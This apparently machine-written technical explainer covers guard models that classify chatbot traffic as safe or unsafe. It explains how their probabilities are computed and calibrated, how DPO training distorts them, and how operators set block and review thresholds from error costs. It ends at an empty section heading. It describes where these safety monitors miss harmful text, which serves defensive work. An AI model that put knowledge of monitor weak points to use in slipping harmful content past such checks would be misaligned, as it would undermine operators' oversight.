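# Calibration of preference-tuned safety classifiers and the setting of block thresholds

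## How a guard model produces a probability, and what calibration means

A guard model is a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one to check user messages, the chatbot's replies, or both. The guard scores how likely each text is to be harmful, and software blocks any text that scores above the block threshold, a number the operator picks. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. Picking a good threshold is much easier if the operator can read the scores as probabilities, so that one in five texts with a score of 0.2 is actually harmful.

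Developers can train a guard to reproduce labels. They can also apply preference tuning, which trains the guard on comparisons between answers or on rewards. After preference tuning, the guard's score may no longer be reliable as a probability.

### From a prompt to a number

When a user types "How do I pick the lock on my own shed?", the guard receives the question inside a longer prompt. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first guard of that name, describes a prompt with four parts: a list of unsafe categories with descriptions, an instruction naming whose messages to judge, the conversation, and the required output format. The template for Llama Guard 4 in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has the same layout. Fourteen default categories, from violent crimes to code interpreter abuse, come before the conversation, and the closing instructions require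 "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and any violated categories on the second. Operators can rewrite the category list, so "harmful" means harmful under the policy in the prompt.

Like any language model, the guard then computes a raw score, or logit, for each token (word or word fragment) that could come next. The guard described in *SEALGuard* (2025) has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the probabilities of the verdict words matter here. In Llama Guard, these words are "safe" and "unsafe", and each is a single token. The first token of the output is therefore the verdict, and Inan and colleagues take the classifier's score from that token's probability.

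Other tokens always take a sliver of probability. The usual remedy, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, applied to nine guards, is to renormalise over the allowed verdict tokens alone. With u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe", the harm probability is

p = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s)) = 1 / (1 + exp(s − u)).

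Suppose the shed question produces u = 4.1 and s = 5.3. Then p = 1 / (1 + exp(1.2)) ≈ 0.23. A softmax over the full vocabulary might give "safe" 0.70 and "unsafe" 0.21, with the remaining 0.09 spread over other tokens. Dividing 0.21 by 0.91, the total for the two labels, gives the same 0.23.

The last step is to compare p with a threshold. In *OpenGuardrails*, a paper on their own moderation platform, Wang and Li (2025) define the result as "unsafe" whenever p is at or above the threshold, and give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as sample settings. The shed question passes at all three, but a threshold of 0.2 would block it. An operator who reads only the word the guard prints is also using a threshold, because picking the likelier of the two tokens is the same as setting the threshold at 0.5.

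The formula depends only on the difference u − s, which is called the log-odds and equals log(p / (1 − p)). Here it is −1.2. A log-odds of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, 2.2 to 0.9, 4.6 to 0.99 and 6.9 to 0.999. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the log-odds as much as going from 0.5 to 0.91, although the change in probability is much smaller. Training acts on logits, so its effects are easiest to follow on this scale.

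In *Know When You're Wrong*, a study of confidence in general language models, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) retrieved only the 20 most likely tokens and assigned zero probability to any answer outside that list. An operator who reads a guard model's output this way will sometimes get a harm probability of exactly 0 or 1 when the model's own value was only close to 0 or 1.

### Prompts and replies, tokens and heads

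Guard models classify whether a user's message is harmful (prompt classification) or whether the chatbot's reply is (response classification). For prompt classification, Meta instructs developers to leave the reply out of the guard's input. Response classification requires both the message and the reply, since the message gives the reply its context.

A guard model's score for a reply can depend partly on whether the prompt is safe. Liu and colleagues replaced the chatbot's reply with a single space, which cannot be harmful, and asked three Llama Guard versions to classify it. Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 63 percent when the user's message was safe and 16 percent when it was unsafe. It therefore makes sense to treat the prompt and reply scores as separate, each with its own threshold, as *PGuard* (2026) does.

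Guards also differ in where the probability comes from. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard family with a generative version, which writes its verdict as text, and a streaming version, which uses a classification head. The head is a small added layer that maps the model's internal state to class probabilities after every token, so an operator can cut off a reply midway. Its output covers only the classes and needs no renormalising. Calibration means the same thing for both designs, but DPO and RLHF in their usual form change the probabilities of generated text, so they mainly affect guards that write a verdict.

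Qwen3Guard also has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Wang and Li argue that its generative version can't be given a continuous threshold, because the verdict sits inside a line of formatted text instead of coming first. That seems too strong, since after the line's fixed opening the next token is still a choice among a few labels, each with a logit. Hu (2026) reads scores from general-purpose models this way in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark of content moderators, and Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) report probability-based measures for Qwen3Guard itself in *Safety Reconstructed*. The operator still has to decide whether the probability of "controversial" counts towards harm.

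### How developers train the verdict

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs texts with correct labels. Inan and colleagues had in-house experts label 13,997 prompts and responses and trained on three quarters of them; the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives 1.19 million samples for the generative version. Training minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct label. For the shed question at p = 0.23, the loss is 0.26 if the label is "safe" and 1.46 if it is "unsafe". When similar texts carry mixed labels, the average loss is lowest if the predicted probability of "unsafe" equals the share labelled "unsafe", so SFT trains the model to match the label frequencies in its data.

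Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs pairs: for each input, one chosen answer and one rejected answer. For a guard and a harmful prompt, the chosen answer might be "unsafe" and the rejected one "safe". A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model. In the form that Xie and colleagues give, rearranged slightly, the loss on one pair is

−log σ(β · (gain of chosen − gain of rejected)),

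where "gain" is the rise in an answer's log-probability since the reference model and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. DPO thus rewards a widening gap between the two answers. The constant beta (β) sets how strongly training holds the model to its reference, with a smaller beta allowing larger departures.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also begins with comparisons, but uses them indirectly. People choose the better of two answers, and a separate reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The main model then generates answers of its own, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes those that score above expectation more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Guard developers can drop the human comparisons and pay a reward whenever the verdict matches a known label, which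 is reinforcement learning on verdicts. Either way the training rewards a high score for the answer produced. (Developers also use finished guards to supply the reward when they train a chatbot. That changes the chatbot and leaves the guard as it was.)

### Calibration

A guard's harm probabilities are calibrated if one in five of all texts that score 0.2 is harmful, and the proportion of harmful texts likewise matches every other score. Calibration describes groups of texts, so the shed question alone can't show that 0.23 was the right score for it.

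Most papers instead measure the guard's confidence in whichever label it predicts. If the harm probability is p, the confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A text with harm probability 0.1 gets the verdict "safe" with confidence 0.9. With two labels, confidence cannot fall below 0.5, which is why Hu's charts start there. A guard is calibrated in this sense if verdicts given with 90 percent confidence are correct 90 percent of the time, and overconfident if they are correct less often. An overconfident guard's log-odds are too far from zero, in either direction.

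To check, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. As *VOLTA* (2026) puts it, deviations from the identity line indicate miscalibration, and points below the line are overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the picture into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

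where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented guard with 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.98 | 43 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

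The ECE is 0.10, or 10 percent, and all three points fall below the line. Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10 percent as poor. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports a lower ECE, 4.3 percent, for one of its guards.

ECE has weaknesses that matter when comparing papers. It depends on how predictions are binned. Liu and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. When most predictions are above 0.9, nearly all of them fall into one or two of the equal-width bins. Small samples also bias the estimate upwards. And because ECE uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether the guard was overconfident or underconfident.

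For setting a threshold, though, the worst weakness of an ECE computed on confidence is that it can completely miss errors in the harm probability. Take 50 texts scored 0.9, of which 40 are harmful, and 50 texts scored 0.1, of which none are harmful. All 100 verdicts have confidence 0.9, and 40 + 50 = 90 of them are correct, so the ECE is zero. But the harm probability is 0.1 too high in both groups, because the actual shares of harmful texts are 0.8 and 0. The overconfidence of the "unsafe" verdicts cancels the underconfidence of the "safe" ones. A block threshold acts on the harm probability, so an operator should bin the texts by that probability and compare the average score in each bin with the share of texts that are harmful.

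### Ranking

Other measures depend only on the order of the scores or on which side of a threshold each score falls, not on their exact values. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the operator blocks. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the operator blocks, so the miss rate is one minus recall. Both change as the threshold moves. To compare guards fairly, researchers often fix the false-positive rate at a value such as 1 percent and report recall at that rate.

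AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn harmful text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Guard papers often report AUPRC instead, the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of blocked texts that are harmful. Unlike AUROC, AUPRC depends on the base rate, the share of harmful texts in the dataset. Xie and colleagues use AUROC for a different task, telling a model's correct predictions from its wrong ones, so their values don't measure how well the model separates harmful text from harmless.

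Ranking and calibration can come apart completely. In the table below, guard B is guard A with 4 added to every log-odds.

| Text | Truth | Log-odds, A | Harm probability, A | Log-odds, B | Harm probability, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmless | −3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | harmless | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 3 | harmless | −1 | 0.27 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 4 | harmful | 1 | 0.73 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 5 | harmful | 2 | 0.88 | 6 | 0.998 |

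The two harmful and three harmless texts form six harmful-harmless pairs. Both guards give the harmful text the higher probability in every pair, so both have an AUROC of 1. Guard A's probabilities add up to about 2.0, the actual number of harmful texts, but guard B's add up to nearly 4.6. Five texts are too few to establish calibration, but an overshoot of that size on a large sample would rule it out. At a threshold of 0.5, guard A makes no mistakes, while guard B blocks everything, so its recall and false-positive rate are both 100 percent. Raising guard B's threshold by the same 4 units of log-odds, to a probability of 0.982, eliminates its mistakes.

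The same holds for any strictly increasing change to the scores, because it keeps the texts in the same order. The exception is when rounding pushes many scores to exactly 0 or 1, because no threshold can separate texts with the same score.

Conversely, a guard that gives all five texts a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on this set, since two of the five are harmful, but it is useless, with an AUROC of 0.5.

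Real models show the split in milder form. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that calibration had worsened in newer networks even as their classification errors fell. Among the guards that Lek and colleagues tested, the largest Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC (94.1 percent, against 92.7 for their own LLaDA-Guard) but a higher average ECE (13.8 percent, against 8.8). An operator who can tune the threshold on labelled traffic might reasonably prefer Qwen3Guard, while one who has to rely on the probabilities without adjustment would be better off with LLaDA-Guard.

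## How costs of error determine the block threshold

An operator can make two mistakes with a text: block it when it is harmless, or allow it when it is harmful. Let c_FP be the cost of a wrongful block (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of missed harm (a false negative). If the text is harmful with probability p, blocking it costs (1 − p) · c_FP on average, and allowing it costs p · c_FN. Blocking is at least as cheap as allowing when (1 − p) · c_FP ≤ p · c_FN, which rearranges to

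p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the block threshold. The usual reference for this rule is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so an operator can measure both in wrongful blocks and doesn't need to put a dollar figure on harm.

### Applying the rule

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The question about picking the lock on a shed has a harm probability of 0.23, so it is probably harmless, and the guard would print "safe". The operator should still block it, because allowing it costs 0.23 × 20 = 4.6 on average and blocking it costs 0.77, where a wrongful block costs 1. Elkan applies the same logic to a bank that refuses a large credit card transaction even though the transaction is most likely legitimate.

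Under the rule, a threshold t implies that a miss costs (1 − t) / t times as much as a wrongful block. The sample settings of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 that Wang and Li give for OpenGuardrails therefore suit operators whose cost ratios are 2.3, 1 and 0.43, all far below 20.

Wrongful blocks can also be the more serious error. Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, built a guard for legal and compliance questions, where people often quote a criminal statute to ask what it covers. Before adaptation, the model blocked 85 of 238 harmless questions. Chen's objective assigns a penalty of 1 to a miss and more than 2 to a wrongful block, which by Elkan's rule calls for a threshold above two thirds. But Chen uses the penalty only to decide when to send a question from a fast first model to a slower one. Both models still output the more likely label, so their block threshold is 0.5.

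The simple formula assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. In Elkan's general version, c_FP is the cost of blocking a harmless text minus the cost of allowing it, and c_FN is the cost of allowing a harmful text minus the cost of blocking it. If missed harm costs 20, an annoyed user costs 1, and every block, right or wrong, adds 0.5 for handling appeals, then c_FP is 1.5, c_FN is 19.5, and the threshold rises from 0.048 to 0.071. Elkan found an error of this kind in a well-known dataset of German loan applications. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

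*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the formula to calibrated scores for security alerts, then adds a safety rule that analysts should also see highly uncertain alerts slightly below the threshold. If the probabilities and costs are right, this rule makes decisions worse, because the formula already accounts for the uncertainty. The rule is justified only as protection against errors in the probabilities or costs.

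### What overconfidence does to the threshold

Suppose training has stretched the guard's log-odds, as DPO can, so that the reported log-odds are a times the true log-odds. The software blocks when the reported log-odds exceed log(c_FP / c_FN), which happens when the true log-odds exceed log(c_FP / c_FN) / a.

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful block, the threshold should have log-odds of −3.00. If a = 3, the classifier instead blocks at true log-odds of −1.00, a probability of 0.27. That threshold would be correct if a miss cost only 2.7 times as much as a wrongful block (the cube root of 20).

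| Cost of a miss, in wrongful blocks | Correct threshold | True probability at which it acts if a = 3 | Cost ratio it then suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.952 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.37 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 4.6 |

Suppose a text has a true harm probability of 0.2, so its true log-odds are −1.39. The guard outputs log-odds of −4.16, which correspond to a harm probability of 0.015, so the operator lets the text through. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for blocking it. Over 1,000 such texts, the operator lets through 200 harmful ones, for a loss of 4,000 instead of 800.

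An underconfident guard leads to the opposite mistake. With a = 0.5, the same threshold corresponds to a true probability of 0.0025, so the operator blocks many texts that should pass. Each of these mistakes costs less on average than one wrongful block, but there may be many of them because most traffic is harmless.

When both kinds of error cost the same, the threshold is 0.5, and tripling the log-odds doesn't change which scores fall above it because the log-odds there are zero. A guard can therefore keep its accuracy at the default threshold of 0.5 and still be badly wrong at the low threshold its operator needs. Average calibration error isn't a reliable warning either. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on detectors of prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a model's instructions), relays the argument that a low pooled expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't bound the risk, because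 it doesn't show where in the score range the errors lie. For an operator with a threshold of 0.048, the scores near that threshold matter most.

Lek and colleagues' overconfident error rate comes closer to measuring the relevant fault. It is the share of texts that a guard misclassifies with more than 90 percent confidence. When such an error is a miss, the guard has given a harmful text a harm probability below 0.1, so even a block threshold of 0.1 would not have caught it. Qwen3Guard's rate was substantially higher than LLaDA-Guard's.

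### Choosing the threshold from labelled traffic

An operator with enough labelled traffic can find the right threshold by trying out different values on labelled texts, without knowing a or even that the scores are distorted. This works because the guard with a = 3 still ranks texts exactly as a calibrated guard would. At a threshold of 1/8,001, or about 0.000125, it blocks the same texts that the calibrated guard blocks at 0.048.

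Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat every feature of an example as independent evidence, tend to rank examples well but give probabilities that are far too extreme, so Elkan recommends finding their threshold empirically. *Cost-sensitive Multi-class Classification* describes two rival approaches. One picks the threshold from a curve of measured error rates, and the other keeps the theoretical threshold and tries to improve the probabilities.

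The cost saving reported in *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) doesn't support the paper's conclusion that calibration is the part of the system worth engineering. Kotte's system answers easy queries with a small language model and passes hard ones to a larger model. Recalibrating the small model's uncertainty cut its ECE from 0.12 to 0.03, and the system then reached its target accuracy at a cost of 2.08 per query, against 2.24 for a tuned confidence threshold. But the recalibration never reverses the order of two queries, so any rule Kotte could apply afterwards was already available as a cutoff on the raw uncertainty. The saving must come from the choice of uncertainty signal or from how Kotte picked the cutoff.

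The procedure for a guard is short:

1. Draw a random sample of recent traffic and have people label it without seeing the guard's scores.
2. To meet a false-positive budget, sort the harmless texts by score and place the threshold so that only the permitted share reaches it. With 1,000 harmless texts and a budget of 1 percent, that means the tenth-highest score, provided there are no ties.
3. To minimise cost instead, count the wrongful blocks and misses at every candidate threshold, weight them by c_FP and c_FN, and take the threshold with the lowest total. (If harmful texts make up a different share of the sample than of the traffic, the counts need reweighting first.)
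4. Check the result on labelled texts that played no part in the choice.

The Python library scikit-learn has a ready-made tool for the third step, which searches for the cheapest threshold by cross-validation.

Sampling error limits how precisely a labeled sample can measure a threshold's false-positive rate. If 10 of 1,000 fresh harmless texts score above the threshold, the estimated rate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 percent. For a million harmless messages a day, that interval corresponds to 5,000 to 18,000 wrongful blocks. With ten times as many labeled texts and the same observed rate, the interval would narrow to about 0.8 to 1.2 percent. Chen's adapted guard wrongly blocked 1 of 238 harmless questions, or 0.42 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1 to 2.3 percent.

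*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) proves a bound on the false-positive rate when the threshold is set using only safe texts. With m independent safe texts and a target false-positive rate of q, the true rate is at most q + √(log(2/δ) / 2m) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 texts and δ = 0.05, the added term is 4.3 percentage points, so a target of 1 percent guarantees only that the true rate is at most 5.3 percent. Reducing the added term to half a percentage point takes about 74,000 texts. The bound is loose because it covers every possible threshold at once, and the interval for a single fixed threshold is much tighter.

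Neither calculation limits missed harm, which is harder to measure because harmful texts are scarcer. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful, a sample with 1,000 harmless texts contains about ten harmful ones. If the classifier catches eight of those ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its recall is 49 to 94 percent. With a cost ratio of 20, each harmful text also counts as much as 20 harmless ones, so a single odd label can move the lowest-cost threshold a long way.

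### How the two approaches compare in practice

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested both approaches on six datasets, four involving safety or moderation and two involving filtering search results. Most of their models return a decision score directly instead of writing text, and they included the smallest Qwen3Guard for comparison. They set a limit on the share of allowed texts that are harmful, at six levels from 5 to 50 percent, and compared three ways of choosing a threshold.

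The first method treats the scores as harm probabilities and sets the threshold equal to the budget. If the scores are calibrated, every allowed text has a harm probability below the budget, so the average is below it too. The second method picks the most permissive threshold that meets the budget on a labelled sample of 250 to 1,051 items. The third, Learn Then Test, works through a fixed list of thresholds. It accepts each one only if a statistical test on the labelled sample shows that it meets the budget, and it stops at the first failure.

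| Method | Settings with a measurable result | Over budget on new data | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 250 | 42.0% | 7.09 | 73.26 |
| Best threshold on the sample | 209 | 51.7% | 1.17 | 8.57 |
| Certified threshold | 153 | 7.8% | 0.10 | 3.47 |

The second method went over budget more often than the first, but usually by very little. This is expected because a threshold set right at the limit on one sample has about an even chance of exceeding it on the next. Trusting the scores led to much larger overruns. Certification avoided nearly all of them, but it often produced no threshold. At a budget of 5 percent, it produced a threshold with a measurable result in only 10 of 47 cases.

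Setting the threshold from a labelled sample greatly improved Qwen3Guard's results on a prompt-injection dataset. The guard had an AUROC of 0.968 and an ECE of 47.4 percent, so it ranked texts very well but its probabilities were very poorly calibrated. With a budget of 15 percent and a threshold of 0.15, 47.8 percent of the allowed texts were harmful, compared with half of all texts in the dataset. The threshold from the labelled sample reduced the harmful share of allowed texts to 14.7 percent and still allowed 94.1 percent of harmless texts.

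These numbers are weak evidence about preference tuning, because a guard trained on general harm may not classify prompt injection as "unsafe". Messoudi and Mansar also used the probability of the "unsafe" token without renormalising it. On WildGuardMix, a moderation dataset closer to the guard's purpose, the guard's ECE was 8.5 percent, and trusting its scores kept it within the budget.

### Scores with too few distinct values

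Choosing a threshold from data works only if the classifier produces enough distinct scores. *ConformalGuard* (2026) set thresholds to keep the false-positive rate within a limit for BERT, a small older language model, and for two general-purpose models, Claude and GPT-4o. With a 1 percent limit, BERT caught 99.5 percent of harmful items, Claude 87.5 percent and GPT-4o 56.4 percent. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only about 0.1 percent of harmless items, because so many harmless items shared the next lower score that flagging them too would have exceeded the limit. With a 5 percent limit, GPT-4o caught 88.7 percent of harmful items, while Claude's results did not change.

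Two standard recalibration methods produced identical decisions for Claude and for GPT-4o, since neither method can separate items with the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports a worse case, in which a guard that reasons before its verdict gave 99.8 percent of texts a score of zero or one. With the false-positive rate capped at 1 percent, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

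### When calibrated values still help

Calibrated scores are most useful when costs change. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a paper on medical classifiers, calibration lets the user work out how to move the threshold when the cost ratio or class balance shifts. An operator who raises the cost of a miss from 20 to 100 times that of a wrong block can lower the threshold directly from 0.048 to 0.01. The advantage is modest if the operator has kept a recent labelled sample, because searching it for a new threshold takes seconds.

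The benefit of calibration is larger when the costs of error differ from text to text. Zadrozny and Elkan, in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*, single out this situation as one that calls for accurate probabilities. The same request for dangerous instructions may do more harm if the chatbot can run code, or if the user is a child. With calibrated scores, software can compute a threshold for each text from that text's costs. Without them, the operator needs a labelled sample for every combination of circumstances.

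Llama Guard 4 has fourteen harm categories, and an operator may also want a much lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction than for defamation. The operator then needs scores that are calibrated within each category, because a guard that is calibrated over all traffic can still score weapons too low and defamation too high. The rarest categories are often the most serious, but they have the fewest labelled examples.

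Operators who combine guards also need scores on a common scale. Suppose one calibrated guard reports log-odds of 1 for a text, and a second guard, which exaggerates its log-odds by a factor of a = 3, reports −3 instead of −1. The average is −1, a harm probability of 0.27, but it should be 0, a probability of 0.5. The overconfident guard gets three times its proper weight. Even if both guards are calibrated, the operator should check the combined score, because the right way to combine them depends on how much their evidence overlaps.

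The case for calibration is stronger when the operator has few labels. At a 10 percent error level, the test that Messoudi and Mansar use can't certify a 5 percent budget with fewer than 45 texts that the guard would allow, even if none of them is harmful. A 1 percent budget requires at least 230 such texts, and a 0.1 percent budget requires 2,302. A calibrated score gives a usable threshold without any labels, but the operator has to trust the calibration, because checking it on local traffic also requires labels.

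### Adding human review

Many operators can send doubtful texts to a human reviewer instead of deciding automatically. Let a review cost r, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Review then has a lower expected cost than allowing when p > r / c_FN, and a lower expected cost than blocking when p < 1 − r / c_FP. This gives two thresholds, and the operator allows texts below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and reviews the rest.

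With c_FP = 1, c_FN = 20 and r = 0.2, the operator should review texts with harm probabilities between 0.01 and 0.8. The text with a true probability of 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.2 if reviewed, 0.8 if blocked and 4 if allowed. If a review cost more than about 0.95, either blocking or allowing would have a lower expected cost at every probability.

Reviewer errors greatly lower the upper threshold, above which blocking a text outright has a lower expected cost than sending it to review. If reviewers miss one harmful text in ten, the expected cost of review is 0.2 + 2p, where p is the probability that the text is harmful, and the upper threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.27. The lower threshold rises only from 0.010 to 0.011.

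Overconfidence narrows the range of true probabilities sent to review at both ends. With a = 3 and perfect reviewers, the nominal thresholds of 0.01 and 0.8 correspond to true probabilities of 0.18 and 0.61. A text with a true probability of 0.1 is therefore allowed without review, and its expected loss is 2 instead of 0.2.

Labelled traffic can supply both thresholds here as well, but finding the lower one requires many labels. Only one text in a hundred is harmful near that threshold, so labelling 1,000 texts there would turn up about ten harmful ones.

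### What vendors publish about scores and thresholds

Meta now gives less guidance on thresholds than it used to. In an early Llama Guard card, it told users to apply "a desired threshold" to the guard's score, as a user quotes it in *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard*, a forum thread started by ctdfuji. The Llama Guard 3 card, copied on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, also mentions thresholding. The Llama Guard 4 card, copied on Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page, gives no advice on scores or thresholds and reports only one operating point for each kind of input. For English replies, the guard catches 69 percent of harmful texts and wrongly flags 11 percent of harmless ones.

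Those two figures are enough for a rough cost estimate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies are harmful, a miss costs 20 and a wrongful block costs 1. The guard misses 31 harmful replies, at a cost of 620, and wrongly blocks 1,089 harmless ones, for a total cost of 1,709. Having no guard would cost 2,000, but it would be the cheaper option if less than about 0.8 percent of replies were harmful. Real traffic probably contains more obviously harmless text than Meta's test set, which would make the guard look better, but an operator with costs like these can't just accept the default verdict.

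OpenAI has changed its guidance on moderation scores more than once. Its older documentation, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, warned that scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) then announced calibrated scores that would be significantly more consistent across future models. A forum post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, added that thresholds set on one model should work very similarly on the next. OpenAI's current guide, *Moderation*, more cautiously describes the scores as the model's confidence, advises against treating them as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that policies built on them "may need recalibration over time".

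OpenAI has not published evidence that would let an operator check the calibration claim. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives an AUPRC for each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, but AUPRC measures only ranking. The document gives no calibration error or thresholds. In another forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer asks how to choose thresholds, and someone suggests in reply that OpenAI publish the cutoffs behind its own flags. In the guide's sample output, the model gives a frame from a war film a score of 0.377 for graphic violence and doesn't flag it in that category, so the cutoff must be higher than that. If the scores are calibrated, OpenAI is treating a missed case of graphic violence as less than about 1.65 times as costly as a wrongful flag.

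Microsoft's Azure service uses severity levels instead of probabilities. It blocks text at medium severity and above by default, and Microsoft advises customers who find errors to try different severity thresholds for each harm category. The cost formula doesn't apply directly to these levels because they grade how bad the content is, not how likely it is to be harmful. The sample code on an earlier Hugging Face model card for IBM's Granite Guardian prints a probability of risk. IBM says the newer version gives its judgement inside score tags, with or without written reasoning first.

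Google's Perspective API, which scores comments for toxicity, will end after December 31, 2026, with no direct support for migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A threshold tuned on Perspective's scores has no fixed equivalent on another model's scale, so users will have to choose new thresholds. To do so, they will need either a replacement with calibrated scores or newly labeled data.

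## What DPO does to the verdict probability

Developers train several guard models with DPO after supervised fine-tuning, to correct their verdicts on texts that the fine-tuned guard judges inconsistently. The guards usually classify better afterwards, but DPO also pushes their harm probabilities towards 0 and 1. For a guard that answers with a single word, the size of this shift can be derived from the loss function.

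### How guard developers use DPO

In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. They began with SFT on about 127,000 examples with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The fine-tuned guard then answered each training item several times, using random sampling. Items with both right and wrong answers went into the DPO set, with a right answer as the chosen output and a wrong one as the rejected output. Three further guards, trained on different parts of the data, supplied more such items. The largest guard, with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 15,000 pairs. Items with more wrong answers received larger weights, within a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Beta was 0.01, and Liu and colleagues added the SFT loss with a weight of 2 to keep the model from collapsing.

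*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used two SFT stages before DPO. After the first, the guard answered each item three times. Items with three right answers needed no more work. Items with three wrong answers went to the second SFT stage, because DPO had no right answer to prefer. Items with one or two right answers became DPO pairs. The pairs include written reasoning, but the finished guard outputs only labels for intent, category and safety.

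Two other guards check the reasoning that a chatbot writes before its answer. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers conversations with images, and *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers text. Both teams had three general-purpose models label every training item. They used the items on which the models agreed for SFT and the disputed ones for DPO, with the majority's analysis and verdict as the chosen output and the minority's as the rejected one. Xiang and colleagues then ran a second DPO round on 1,013 pairs, 726 from items that the guard still misjudged and 287 from three-way splits that human experts had settled.

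All four papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which they compute from the printed verdicts.

| Guard | F1 before DPO | F1 after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 81.0 | 82.0 | +1.0 |
| GuardReasoner, 3B | 81.9 | 82.6 | +0.7 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 83.3 | 84.0 | +0.7 |
| DT-Guard, 4B | 86.4 | 87.8 | +1.4 |
| GuardTrace-VL, 3B, first round | 90.7 | 92.1 | +1.4 |
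| GuardTrace-VL, 3B, second round | 92.1 | 93.1 | +1.0 |
| ReasoningShield, 1B | 76.8 | 86.3 | +9.5 |

The ReasoningShield row compares two separate training runs with the same amount of data, one with SFT alone and one with SFT followed by DPO. In the other rows, DPO added to the earlier training, so part of the gain may come from the extra training on hard items. GuardReasoner's averages also include a third task, detecting whether a chatbot refused a request. On the task of detecting harmful prompts alone, its smallest model's F1 fell from 78.6 to 77.2 after DPO.

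None of the four papers includes calibration error in its main results. A guard's probabilities could become far too extreme without changing its F1 or the AUPRC that GuardReasoner also reports.

ReasoningShield, from Li and colleagues, does let operators trade missed harmful items against wrongful blocks without a probability. It has a middle label, "potentially harmful", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (permissive mode). On 300 items from the WildGuard test set, half of them harmful, strict mode caught 88 percent of harmful items with a precision of 83 percent. Permissive mode caught 72 percent with a precision of 96.4 percent. These figures imply that strict mode wrongly flags about 18 percent of harmless items and permissive mode about 2.7 percent. If 1 percent of traffic is harmful, strict mode is the better choice only when a miss is more than about 95 times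 as bad as a wrongful block. An operator who considers a miss 20 times as bad should choose permissive mode. A threshold between the two modes might suit that operator even better, but the labels don't allow one.

### The optimum for a one-word verdict

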